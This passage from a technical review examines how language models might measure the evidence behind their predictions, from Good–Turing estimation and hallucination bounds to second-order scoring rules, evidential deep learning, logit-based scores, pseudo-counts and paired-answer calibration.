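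One of their tools came from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park. Good–Turing estimation estimates the missing mass, the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared. The estimate is the share of observations that are the only one of their kind. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 12 of them are the only specimens of their species in the catch, the estimated chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species is 12%. This is reasonable because, if the naturalist set aside each butterfly in turn and compared it with the other 99, 12 of the 100 would belong to a species not found among the rest.

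The same reasoning lowers a small count r to (r + 1) × N(r + 1) ÷ N(r), where N(r) is the number of different items that occur r times. If 1,000 word pairs occur once and 300 occur twice, each pair that occurs once counts as 2 × 300 ÷ 1,000 = 0.6 occurrences. The remaining probability goes to pairs that have never occurred.

Back-off, which Slava Katz introduced in 1987, uses the counts to choose a context. If the full sequence has occurred often enough, the model uses that sequence's count, slightly reduced. Otherwise it drops the earliest word and tries the shorter context, which has usually occurred more often.

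Kneser–Ney smoothing, from the 1990s, subtracts a fixed amount from every count and gives the freed probability to the prediction from the shorter context. If the amount is 0.75, then after a context that occurred once, 75% of the prediction comes from the shorter context and 25% from the single observation. After a context that occurred 1,000 times with 10 different next words, the shorter context contributes 10 × 0.75 ÷ 1,000, or less than 1%. The number of observations thus controls how much the model relies on them.

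For the shorter contexts, Kneser–Ney smoothing counts how many different words come before a word instead of how often the word occurs. "Francisco" may be frequent, but it nearly always follows "San", so it gets little probability after other words. This is a little like counting sources instead of copies, because a thousand repetitions of "San Francisco" add no more to the count than a single one does.

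An n-gram model outputs a single probability that is as ambiguous as any other, but anyone with the model's table can look up the counts behind it. The table counts exact strings, so occurrences of "the doctor was late" add nothing to the count for "the physician was late". The number of possible sequences also grows exponentially with n, so most long ones have a count of zero. Neural networks overcame both problems by sharing weights between contexts, but as a result they have no entry where one could look up n_c.

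### What facts seen once reveal about errors

One theory of why base models make up facts uses Good and Turing's estimate. Kalai and Vempala introduced the theory in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended it to cover questions and "I don't know" answers, and also argued that the usual grading of models rewards guessing.

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people whose birthday it gives only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, a new statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday is not in the corpus. A name doesn't reveal a birthday, so for these people the model can only guess, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. A base model that answers birthday questions from this source should therefore be wrong at least about 20% of the time.

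The general proof connects writing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are true texts, drawn from the training distribution, and half are false but plausible texts, drawn evenly from all the possible ones. The task is to decide whether each text is valid. Any language model can take this test: if there are E false texts, it accepts a text as valid when it gives it a probability above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it. With V as the number of valid texts, Kalai and colleagues prove that

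rate of false output ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V ÷ E − δ

A model can fail the test in two ways, and each implies false output. Accepting a false text adds 1/(2E) to its error rate on the test, because the false texts share half the test equally. But the model must have given that text a probability of more than 1/E, so the text adds over twice as much to the rate of false output. The model can also fail by rejecting true texts. A calibrated model gives the texts below the threshold the same total probability as they have in the training distribution. Each true text below the threshold can have a probability of at most 1/E, so nearly all the rest of that total must go to false texts.

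The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from calibrated in this sense. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution. This is a weak requirement, since even a model that gives every text the same probability meets it. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is also the slope of the training loss as the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold are scaled up or down together. Pretraining should therefore make δ small, by the same argument Nakkiran and colleagues use for calibration.

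For a birthday that never occurs in the training data, the model can do no better than chance on the test. Doubling an error rate of one half gives 1, so the bound for such birthdays is close to 100%. Their share of all questions is the missing mass, which the share of facts seen once estimates. The exact result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

rate of false answers ≥ s − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

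N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions that exactly one example answers, divided by N. If s is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound is about 19% with a billion birthday examples and 8% with a million. With 10,000 it is below zero and guarantees nothing. The "20%" of the simple version is therefore the limit that the bound approaches as N grows. For very large collections the bound is also nearly tight, because there is a calibrated model with an error rate at most slightly above s.

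Miao and Kearns tested the relationship with bigram models trained on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows the second share to be lower because the models also became less well calibrated. In another experiment, they trained T5-small, a small language model, on invented biographies and deliberately worsened its calibration by repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training. Its rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%. By contrast, repeating examples late in training made two GPT-2 models worse, but repeating them at the start reduced their false statements by 8–10%.

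### The limits of the bound

The theorem about facts seen once assumes that the training data contains no errors, that each question has one correct answer with only one way to write it, and that the model is asked questions from the same distribution as in training. Kalai and colleagues expect the model to make more errors if the data contains mistakes or a fact can be stated in several ways. The most important assumption is that the facts are arbitrary, so that knowing some of them does not help with the others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts these with systematic facts, which follow from rules. For example, if a sum appears only once in the training data, that does not imply that the model will get other sums wrong.

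*Innovation* (2026) notes that the 2023 version of the theory defines a fact as any statement that the source of the documents could produce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia does not contain.

The bound is also only a minimum. Almost every national capital appears many times in the training data, so the bound for capitals is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles are usually mentioned several times too, so their bound is low, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest this is because neural networks store titles less reliably than a database does. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) studies limited memory as a cause of false statements, without assuming that a model must give some probability to unseen facts.

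A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does a database that answers only the questions it contains. The bound allows this because neither is calibrated, so their δ is large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. In the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they add that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

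Adding "I don't know" to the training data is not enough, because a base model learns this answer as a proportion too. Suppose the training text answers 5% of birthday questions with "I don't know". A calibrated model can then give that answer to 5% of questions about people who are not in its training data, and invent a date for the other 95%. The 5% reflects how often the writers declined to answer, which is unrelated to what is missing from the model's training data.

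The proofs published with *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describe an ideal calibrated model that memorises the answer to every question its training data answers, even if only once. All its errors concern questions that the data never answers, so the theory does not imply that the facts seen once are the ones a model gets wrong. Those facts serve only to estimate how many unanswered questions there are, just as the 12 single butterflies are used to estimate how many species are still missing, without identifying them.

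In this ideal model, the first-order probability shows when a birthday is missing from the training data, because each of the 365 dates gets an equal share. But it does not separate well-supported facts from weakly supported ones. The model gives probability 1 both to Einstein's birthday and to one that appeared in a single obituary, as long as the training text never contains "I don't know" as an answer about either person.

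Real networks don't separate even right and wrong answers so neatly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers would require discarding 52% of the correct ones. A 20% error rate for birthdays likewise describes the whole collection. It applies equally to a list that includes Einstein and to one that includes the person in the obituary, so it doesn't show which of their dates rests on a single document.

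## Why scoring single outcomes cannot teach a model to report its ignorance

Cross-entropy training teaches a model to report only a first-order probability. A model could express its ignorance by also reporting a second-order distribution, which should be wide for a coin thrown twice and narrow for a coin thrown 1,000 times. But no loss can reward truthful reports of this distribution if it scores each report against one outcome at a time.

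### Two beliefs with the same best report

For a coin, the usual second-order distribution is the Beta distribution. If every bias is equally likely at first, then h heads and t tails lead to the belief Beta(h + 1, t + 1) about the chance of heads. One head in 2 throws gives Beta(2, 2), and 500 heads in 1,000 throws give Beta(501, 501). Both have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.016.

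A second-order scoring rule is a loss L(R, y) that depends on the reported distribution R and the outcome y. It is proper if a forecaster with any belief Q can do no better, in expectation, than to report Q. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Suppose m is the mean of Q, which is the forecaster's overall chance of heads. Then

expected loss of reporting R = m × L(R, heads) + (1 − m) × L(R, tails)

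The expected loss depends on Q only through its mean, because L(R, heads) and L(R, tails) are fixed once the forecaster has chosen R. For both coins, the expected loss is half of L(R, heads) plus half of L(R, tails), so any report that is best for one coin is also best for the other. A strictly proper rule would have to make Beta(2, 2) the only best report for the first coin and Beta(501, 501) the only best report for the second, which is impossible. The same proof works for a whole vocabulary of tokens, with each token's loss weighted by its mean probability.

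A scoring rule can be proper without being strictly proper. One example is the negative logarithm of the report's mean probability for the actual outcome. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes Beta(501, 501) has the same expected loss, 0.69, whether they report that distribution or Beta(2, 2). The rule therefore neither punishes nor rewards a truthful report of the spread.

Training scores many outcomes, but it scores each one separately and averages the results, so the best report depends only on the share of heads. The same cancellation removes the count n_c from the minimum of the cross-entropy loss. The proof does not cover losses that score two outcomes of the same coin together, or losses that compare the report with something other than outcomes, such as the string counts that Wang gave to a small model.

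### Averages, penalties and the missing sample size

Researchers had proposed several second-order losses before anyone examined their minima closely. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) set two requirements for such a loss. First, as the sample grows, the uncertainty in the report that minimizes the loss should never rise on average, and at some point it should fall. Second, with unlimited data, that report should shrink to a single point at the true probability.

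The simplest proposal is to average an ordinary loss, such as log loss, over all the probabilities in the reported distribution. Log loss is convex, so its average over a range of probabilities is higher than its value at the mean of the range, and any spread is penalised. The best report therefore puts all its weight on the observed share of heads, which after one head in two throws means reporting complete certainty that the coin is fair.

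Other proposals add a penalty for certainty, which is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the report and the uniform distribution. A result that Bengs and colleagues take from earlier work on Bayesian inference gives the exact minimum. With log loss and a share s of heads, the best report is

Beta(1 + s ÷ λ, 1 + (1 − s) ÷ λ)

The number of throws does not affect the result. If half the throws are heads, λ = 1/2 produces Beta(2, 2) and λ = 1/1,000 produces Beta(501, 501), whether the coin was thrown twice or a million times. Whoever sets λ in effect chooses the sample size that the model's output implies. The table gives the expected losses, which are the same for both coins.

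| Loss | Reporting Beta(2, 2) | Reporting Beta(501, 501) | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss of the mean | 0.69 | 0.69 | Neither |
| Average log loss | 0.83 | 0.69 | Narrow report |
| Average log loss, penalty with λ = 1/2 | 0.90 | 2.06 | Wide report |
| Average log loss, penalty with λ = 1/1,000 | 0.83 | 0.70 | Narrow report |

The formula gives the right answer for a coin thrown N times if λ is 1/N. Bengs and colleagues consider making λ fall as the sample grows, but object that something outside the model would then control the uncertainty. The difficulty is worse for a language model because each context c would need its own penalty of 1/n_c, so the engineers would have to know the count that the model's report was meant to reveal.

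The 2022 paper proves that the first requirement fails when λ is too small and the second fails when λ is too large, but it leaves open whether some value in between satisfies both. For log loss, the formula rules this out because with any fixed λ above zero, the report never shrinks to a point, no matter how much data there is.

The paper also includes a simulation with a fair coin and the Brier score. It measures the spread of the best report by its entropy, which ranges from 0 for complete certainty to 9.97 for a uniform distribution. After ten throws, the entropy was 0 with λ at 0.00001 and 9.6 with λ at 1. When λ was 0.1 or higher, the entropy fell as the number of throws rose. This is what one would expect if the simulation applied the penalty once per sample, but it would not happen if the penalty applied to every throw, as in the loss above. Even then, the spread is hard to interpret,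 because it was about 4.9 after 1,000 throws with λ at 0.1, after 10,000 with λ at 1, and after 100,000 with λ at 10.

### What the general theorem proves

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, move from particular losses to losses in general. They prove that a loss for predicting categories cannot be proper if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the loss is nearly continuous and is lower for one report than for another exactly when the one with the lower loss gave the actual outcome a higher mean probability. The second is that a report sometimes gets a lower loss despite giving the actual outcome a lower mean probability, and the loss does not penalize errors about some categories much more than errors about others. They prove a similar theorem for predicting numbers.

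The first part is incorrect as printed, because with two outcomes the Brier score of the report's mean meets the first condition and is proper. The proof requires a belief whose mean m lies below a certain bound, but for this score the bound is m ÷ 2, and no positive m is less than m ÷ 2. The argument from the mean does show that no rule can be strictly proper.

The second part does hold when there are two outcomes. In that case, its conditions imply that one report scores better than another whichever outcome occurs, so a forecaster whose belief matched the worse report would never report it. Losses that push reports strongly towards the uniform distribution can have this defect.

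Bengs and colleagues write in their conclusion only that there "seems to be no strictly proper" second-order loss, and that their results do not completely exclude one. They could have made a stronger claim, because the argument from the mean excludes every such loss whose expected value exists. They also mention a 1996 paper in which Whitcomb and Benson pointed out a similar problem with one particular score.

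They argue that the loss scores a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over probabilities, against an outcome, when a proper test would need a sample of probabilities. No such sample can exist for a coin, which has only one true chance of heads. They conclude that learning a second-order distribution has to be Bayesian and start from a prior, which then affects how much uncertainty the model reports.

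The prior matters most when data is scarce. Someone who expects coins to be nearly fair might start from Beta(10, 10) instead of a uniform distribution. After one head and one tail, that person's belief has a standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.22. After 500 of each, the standard deviation is 0.016 with either prior. For a fact that appears in one or two documents, even a perfectly truthful second-order distribution would therefore depend heavily on the model's prior, so it would not measure the amount of data alone.

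Researchers can generate a sample of probabilities artificially. Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, ran a teacher model many times on each text, with varied weights or differently worded prompts, and trained a student model to output a distribution that fitted the probabilities from all the runs. The impossibility proof does not apply here, because the loss compares the student's distribution with many sets of probabilities instead of one outcome. The student needs only one run per text and was 11 to 36 times as fast as the teacher that used varied prompts. But the spread of its distribution reflects how much the teacher's probabilities varied between runs. With varied prompts, that variation measures the teacher's sensitivity to wording, which may have little to do with how many documents it learned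 from.

### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning is the best-known attempt to get a second-order distribution from ordinary labelled data. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced the method for image classifiers. The method uses the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes and has one parameter per outcome.

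The network replaces softmax with a function that cannot give negative numbers, and its output for class k is read as the evidence e_k for that class. With K classes,

α_k = e_k + 1, S = α_1 + … + α_K, probability of class k = α_k ÷ S, uncertainty u = K ÷ S

With no evidence, every α_k is 1, the Dirichlet distribution is uniform and u is 1. If a network with ten classes assigns 40 units of evidence to one class and none to the others, S is 50, that class has a probability of 0.82 and u is 0.2. If the evidence really were a number of observations, this would be close to the effective count.

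Sensoy and colleagues tried three losses and chose an average squared error, because the other two produced excessive evidence and were less stable. For each class, with y_k equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, it adds

(y_k − α_k ÷ S)² + (α_k ÷ S) × (1 − α_k ÷ S) ÷ (S + 1)

The first term is the Brier score of the mean, which does not depend on the spread. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as S grows. So at any given mean, reporting more evidence always lowers the loss.

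To counteract this, a regulariser removes the evidence for the correct class, then penalises the divergence of what remains from the uniform distribution. Its weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, so that the network does not settle too early on reporting no evidence.

If an image always has the same label, the loss keeps falling as the evidence for that label grows, because the regulariser ignores evidence for the correct class. No finite amount of evidence minimises the loss, whether the image occurs once or 1,000 times in the training data. The amount of evidence the network finally outputs depends on when training stops and on what the network has learned from other images.

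If the labels conflict, the regulariser does limit the total evidence. For a coin that lands heads half the time, the loss is lowest at a total evidence of 0.24 observations with the regulariser at full weight, and about 48 at a hundredth of that weight. Neither figure changes with the number of throws. At full weight, a coin thrown a million times would get an uncertainty of 0.89, nearly the same as a coin never thrown.

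The method can still detect unfamiliar inputs, because a network uses the same weights for every image, and these may produce little evidence for an image unlike any in its training data. Sensoy and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and then showed it letters. Its predictions were much closer to maximum entropy than those of the other methods they tested. When they rotated an image of the digit 1, an ordinary softmax network confidently classified it as a 2 at angles between 60 and 100 degrees, whereas the evidential network became much less certain beyond about 50 degrees. These tests show that the score can separate familiar from unfamiliar kinds of image, but not that a class with 1,000 examples gets ten times the evidence of a class with 100.

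*Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024 that make similar criticisms of the method. Jürgens and colleagues showed that the reported uncertainty need not vanish with infinite data and depends strongly on settings such as the regulariser's weight. Shen and colleagues found that the method can detect unfamiliar inputs well, but that its output should not be interpreted as Bayesian uncertainty.

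### Do logits keep the evidence that softmax discards?

Language models are not usually trained with evidential losses, but some researchers think their logits already contain the evidence. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the logits of suitable tokens rise during training, so larger logits mean that the model has seen more similar situations. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. On this view, in the earlier example of a question seen either 3 or 3,000 times, the logits would be higher after 3,000 encounters, although the probabilities are the same.

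Their method, LogTokU, takes the K largest logits at each position and treats them directly as Dirichlet parameters α_1 to α_K, with sum α_0. It computes two scores:

aleatoric uncertainty = − sum over k of (α_k ÷ α_0) × [ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α_0 + 1)]

epistemic uncertainty = K ÷ [(α_1 + 1) + … + (α_K + 1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large numbers. The first score is the average entropy of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution, and the second falls as the logits rise. A token counts as reliable if the product of the two scores is low.

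LogTokU tries to address a real problem with methods that rely on probability alone. When asked to name a president, LLaMA-2 gave its most likely first token a probability of only 0.377, because many names are correct. Such methods would mark this easy question as doubtful. LogTokU is meant to detect that several tokens have high logits.

LogTokU also performs well. Ma and colleagues tested several scores on answers from six LLaMA models to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. LogTokU's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.80, which was 0.02 to 0.07 higher than that of entropy, the best alternative. In a second experiment, models labelled the emotions in tweets and gave a second label only if the epistemic score was low. Each second label earned a point if correct and lost one if wrong. Using the epistemic score this way beat the best alternative by 1.6 to 11.4 percentage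 points of the normalised score.

Ma and colleagues' explanation is much weaker than their results. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. In their own example, the logits 20 and 18 produce probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do 30 and 28. Training by likelihood cannot favour one pair over the other, yet the epistemic score is 0.050 for the first pair and 0.033 for the second.

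They reply that training does constrain the level of the logits. They split the cross-entropy loss into an evidential loss and a remainder, which they call a "logits constrainer". The algebra is correct, and each part does change when all the logits rise by the same amount. But the two changes cancel exactly, because the parts add up to the original loss, which does not depend on the level.

The slope of the loss leads to the same conclusion. The correction to each logit is proportional to q − p, the model's probability minus the observed share. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the corrections sum to zero. If each context had its own logits, plain gradient descent would leave their average unchanged whether the model saw the context 3 times or 3,000. The largest logits could still rise while the others fell, and they would rise faster in common contexts, but this would widen the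 gaps between logits, which the probabilities also reflect.

In a real network, the overall level of the logits can vary between contexts. The network computes each token's logit by multiplying its internal state by a list of weights for that token. Suppose we add the same list of numbers to every token's weights. All the logits in a given context then shift by the same amount, but that amount differs between contexts. The model still gives every possible text the same probability and has the same loss, but its LogTokU scores change and may rank two contexts in the opposite order. Maximizing likelihood therefore doesn't require the original order.

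Other parts of training may determine the overall level of the logits. Many engineers use weight decay, which penalises large weights. If the output weights are not shared with another part of the network, minimising the training loss and this penalty together makes the logits average zero in every context. Each logit then equals the logarithm of the token's probability minus the average of these logarithms over the vocabulary. Softmax therefore discards no information in such a model, and anything LogTokU computes from the logits could also be computed from the full list of probabilities.

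The Dirichlet distribution also doesn't match the model's prediction. With parameters 20 and 18, its mean gives the first token a probability of 20 ÷ 38, or 0.53, while the model gives that token 0.88. The aleatoric score is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two options, but the entropy of the model's own probabilities is 0.37. So the aleatoric and epistemic scores describe a different prediction and do not divide the uncertainty in the model's own prediction into two parts.

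### How the scores can still be useful

A score can help detect errors without measuring evidence. LogTokU depends on the gap between the leading tokens and the rest of the vocabulary, which has little effect on entropy because unlikely tokens contribute so little to it. The improvement on TruthfulQA is evidence that this gap carries information about correctness, at least for these models. But Ma and colleagues did not compare their score with the number of relevant training documents, so their experiments do not test the claim about 3 and 3,000 encounters.

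Hayta and colleagues connect softmax with evidence more consistently by setting each α_k to the exponential of the logit instead of the logit itself. The mean of the resulting Dirichlet distribution is then the softmax probability, so any softmax classifier can be described as an evidential one. But they point out that a loss computed from the mean leaves the total, α_0, free to vary. Adding 10 to every logit multiplies this total by about 22,000 without changing any probability.

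They also prove that replacing an evidential loss with its value at the mean changes it little when the evidence is large. For smooth losses, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/α_0. In Sensoy and colleagues' loss, for example, the gap is the variance term. The part of the loss that depends on the spread therefore shrinks as evidence accumulates.

The experiments used recordings of 30 spoken words. The classifier withheld its least certain answers until 99.9% of the remaining ones were right, and each method's score was the share of all recordings it answered correctly. A better measure of uncertainty reaches that accuracy while withholding fewer correct answers.

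| Training | Ranked by entropy | Ranked by total evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with cross-entropy | 88.4% | 62.0% |
| Softmax with cross-entropy and an evidential regulariser | 84.5% | 80.4% |

Even with ordinary training, total evidence contained some information about errors, but much less than entropy did. The regulariser made total evidence far more useful, although entropy was still more informative. The results for total evidence also depended on the function used to convert logits to evidence. At an easier target of 99% accuracy, total evidence from the ordinary softmax model scored 95.5%. When Hayta and colleagues replaced the exponential with softplus, another common function, and kept the same type of loss, this fell to 63.9%, while the result for entropy hardly changed. A measure of the data behind an answer should not depend so much on an arbitrary choice of output function.

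These results differ from those of Ma and colleagues on whether evidence scores beat entropy. They don't contradict each other, because the tasks and the definitions of evidence were different, but one score's advantage on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Anyone using such a score should check it on answers already known to be right or wrong, and choose a separate threshold for each model.

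Companies that sell access to their models often hide the logits. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, therefore train a small open model, the proxy, to imitate the hidden one. They collect several answers from the hidden model to each prompt and train the proxy on those that agree best with one another. They also train a second network to distinguish the proxy's answers from the originals, and train the proxy to produce answers that this network misclassifies as originals. To judge a new answer, they run it through the proxy and apply the LogTokU formulas to the proxy's logits.

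Scoring a hidden model's answers with a proxy trained on those answers improved AUROC by 18.2% on average over the strongest alternatives for hidden models, and a proxy with 1% of the hidden model's size could be enough. The test was whether the answers were correct. The method is also a weak measure of evidential support because the proxy learns about the hidden model only through its answers. Suppose two hidden models give the same answers to every prompt, but one learned a certain fact from a single document and the other from 1,000. Their proxies would have the same training data, and so would give that fact the same score.

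## Estimating ignorance from how far a prediction would move

The estimated probability of heads can be the same for a coin thrown twice and a coin thrown 1,000 times, but one more throw changes the first estimate much more than the second. Several methods therefore estimate a model's ignorance by giving it one more answer and measuring how far its prediction moves. They need two predictions because a single prediction doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

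### From a change in probability to a count

For the coin thrown twice, one more head turns the belief Beta(2, 2) into Beta(3, 2) and raises its mean from 0.5 to 0.6. For the coin thrown 1,000 times, one more head raises the mean of Beta(501, 501) only from 0.5 to about 0.5005.

The size of the change is enough to recover the amount of evidence. Let the belief be Beta(a, b), with n = a + b and mean p = a ÷ n. One more success raises the mean to (a + 1) ÷ (n + 1), so

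change = (a + 1) ÷ (n + 1) − a ÷ n = (1 − p) ÷ (n + 1)

Solving for n gives the effective count:

n = (1 − p) ÷ change − 1

For the first coin this is 0.5 ÷ 0.1 − 1 = 4, and for the second it is 1,002. Each result is two more than the number of throws, because a uniform prior has the same effect as one extra head and one extra tail. Someone who knows the prior can subtract this excess, which would be 20 for a Beta(10, 10) prior.

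Laplace's rule gives 2/3 for each of the four records (1 success in 1 trial, 3 in 4, 5 in 7 and 667 in 1,000), but the formula gives them different effective counts of 3, 6, 9 and 1,002. When a question has two outcomes, the effective count is also the same whichever outcome comes next, which fits Keynes's view that a conclusion and its negation have equal weight.

### Pseudo-counts and the speed of learning

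Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, used the same calculation in programs that learn to play video games. In some games a program has to explore for a long time before it scores any points, so designers give it a bonus for reaching situations it has rarely met. Counting exact screens does not work, because almost no screen ever repeats. Bellemare and colleagues instead trained a density model, which gives a probability to every possible screen. They compared the probability ρ of the current screen with its probability ρ′ after the model had trained on that screen once more, and looked for a count N and a total n such that

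ρ = N ÷ n and ρ′ = (N + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

The solution is n = (1 − ρ′) ÷ (ρ′ − ρ) and N = ρ × n. The total n is the effective count in different notation, and N is the pseudo-count. For the coin thrown twice, N is 2 and n is 4.

In the game *Freeway*, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in line with the number of crossings, although the cars were in different places each time. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times, but the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers, and the ratio between them was also wrong. These errors did little harm to exploration. A program given a bonus based on pseudo-counts got through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which most earlier programs had scored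 close to zero.

The size of a pseudo-count depends on how fast the density model learns. Bellemare and colleagues consider a simple model that moves a fraction α of the way towards each new observation. One more sighting of a screen raises its probability ρ by α × (1 − ρ), so the effective count is 1 ÷ α − 1. If α shrinks as 1/n, this equals the number of observations. If α shrinks more slowly, as 1/n^(2/3), the model's probabilities still converge to the right values, but after a million observations its effective count is only about 10,000. If α stays at 0.001, the effective count is 999 however much data the model is trained on.

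In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) replaced the simple density model with a neural network. The theory requires the effect of one more observation to shrink as 1/n, but their network trained most reliably at a constant learning rate of 0.001. They therefore multiplied the change in log-probability by 0.1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of updates so far. Training on a screen sometimes lowered the probability the network gave that screen, which would imply a negative count, so they treated those changes as zero. Their program reached a higher maximum score than the version with the simpler density model in 52 of 57 games. But the size of its counts depended partly on a schedule they had chosen because it led to good play.

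Someone could apply the same method to a language model by training it for one more step on a document and seeing how far an answer moves. The result would depend on the learning rate, and at a low enough rate every answer would barely move and so seem well supported. Differences between answers might still be informative if every test used the same learning rate.

### Training on two answers

The estimate doesn't depend on the learning rate if the model takes the extra answer as input and has learned how much to change its prediction in response. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train models this way in *Experts Don't Cheat*. They collect two independent answers to each question and train the model to predict the first from the question alone, and the second from the question and the first answer. They compare the model to a student who peeks at a neighbour's answer, which helps only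 if the student doesn't already know the answer.

The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, but it scores two outcomes of the same coin together, so the impossibility result for single outcomes does not apply. If a belief about a coin has mean m and variance v, the chance of two heads in a row is m² + v. That chance is 0.30 for the coin thrown twice and about 0.2502 for the coin thrown 1,000 times, so the two coins no longer have the same best report.

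The variance follows from two probabilities that the model already computes:

variance = p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability that the first answer is y, and p(y | y) is the probability that the second answer is y when the first was also y. For the coin thrown twice, this is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.05, which is the variance of Beta(2, 2). For the other coin, it is about 0.00025. The effective count is p × (1 − p) ÷ variance − 1, which again gives 4 and 1,002.

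The variance has a definite meaning for a neural network even if nothing inside it resembles a Beta distribution. A calibrated model's probability is the average of the true probabilities across all the questions it cannot tell apart. It may give heads 50% for a group of coins because every coin is fair, or because half always land heads and half always tails. Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if it reports both the average of the true probabilities in each group and their variance (with several possible answers, also their covariances). The variance is 0 for the fair coins and 0.25 for the mixed group.

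They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of answers. The two answers are independent once the question is fixed, so a calibrated model must give the pair (y, z) the group's average of p(y) × p(z). Subtracting the product of the averages of p(y) and p(z) leaves their covariance. The theorem holds for any distribution of the true probabilities, and even for a model that has learned very little, provided that the model is calibrated on pairs.

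A small variance then guarantees that most predictions are close to the truth. The model's probability misses the true one by √(variance ÷ β) or more in at most a share β of cases. With β at 5%, at least 95% of the coins that the model treats like the second one have a true chance of heads within 0.07 of 0.5. For the first coin, the error bound is 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities, so the guarantee is uninformative.

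Pairs can also test a model that was not trained on them. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of q, the true probability is p, and y₁ and y₂ are two independent answers, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average of (y₁ − q) × (y₂ − q) is (p − q)², the model's squared error, so we can estimate this error without observing p. With only one answer, the average of (y₁ − q)² also includes the natural variation in the answers. Johnson and colleagues use this to build valid confidence intervals from a separate set of paired answers, even for badly calibrated models.

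### Digits of pi and a frozen lake

To test the method on text, Johnson and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 19 million parameters, on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". Each answer was a true statement about the digit, chosen at random from many, such as its name, its spelling or whether it is even. Early digits came up more often, so the model learned them better. The table gives some of its probabilities for digit 236, an 8 that it had learned, and digit 2,506, which it had not. The last column is p(y) ÷ p(y | y).

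| Digit | Statement | Probability alone | Probability after the same statement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 236 | "That's eight" | 0.057 | 0.055 | 1.0 |
| 236 | "That is 8" | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.99 |
| 2,506 | "That's an even number" | 0.025 | 0.048 | 0.53 |
| 2,506 | "Sure, that's six" | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.25 |
| 2,506 | "That's spelled S E V E N" | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.09 |

The model had learned the first digit but not the second, yet it gave "That is 8", about the first, a lower probability than "That's an even number", about the second. The ratio ranks the two statements correctly. It can also be read as the chance that a guess is right, which for an unknown digit is about half if the guess is "even" and about a tenth if it is "seven". For a calibrated model, the share of statements that are never true answers to the question is at most one minus the average ratio.

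In the experiment, the share of false statements was usually slightly below this limit. Filtering answers by the ratio gave a similar or lower rate of false statements than filtering by total probability, by length-adjusted probability, or by grouping answers with the same meaning. The ratio failed on some odd answers. For the model's answer that the name of digit 236 has eight letters, the ratio was about 15,000, because the model gave this mistake an even lower probability the second time. A calibrated model could never produce a ratio above one. Johnson and colleagues recommend rejecting answers whose ratio is far from one in either direction.

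In a second experiment, the missing knowledge affected safety. An 85-million-parameter transformer learned to imitate experts who walked across a grid with a frozen lake. One patch of ice was unsafe, and the experts always knew where it was, but the model could see it only half the time. If it imitated them naively, it would cross at random whenever the patch was hidden. The patch was in the same place in both demonstrations of a training pair, so the first gave information about where it was safe to walk. When the patch was hidden, the model gave a path across the lake a higher probability after seeing that path once. Accepting only paths with a ratio within 0.05 of one removed the crossings and kept the paths around the lake, even though the training data contained no accidents.

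### More than two answers

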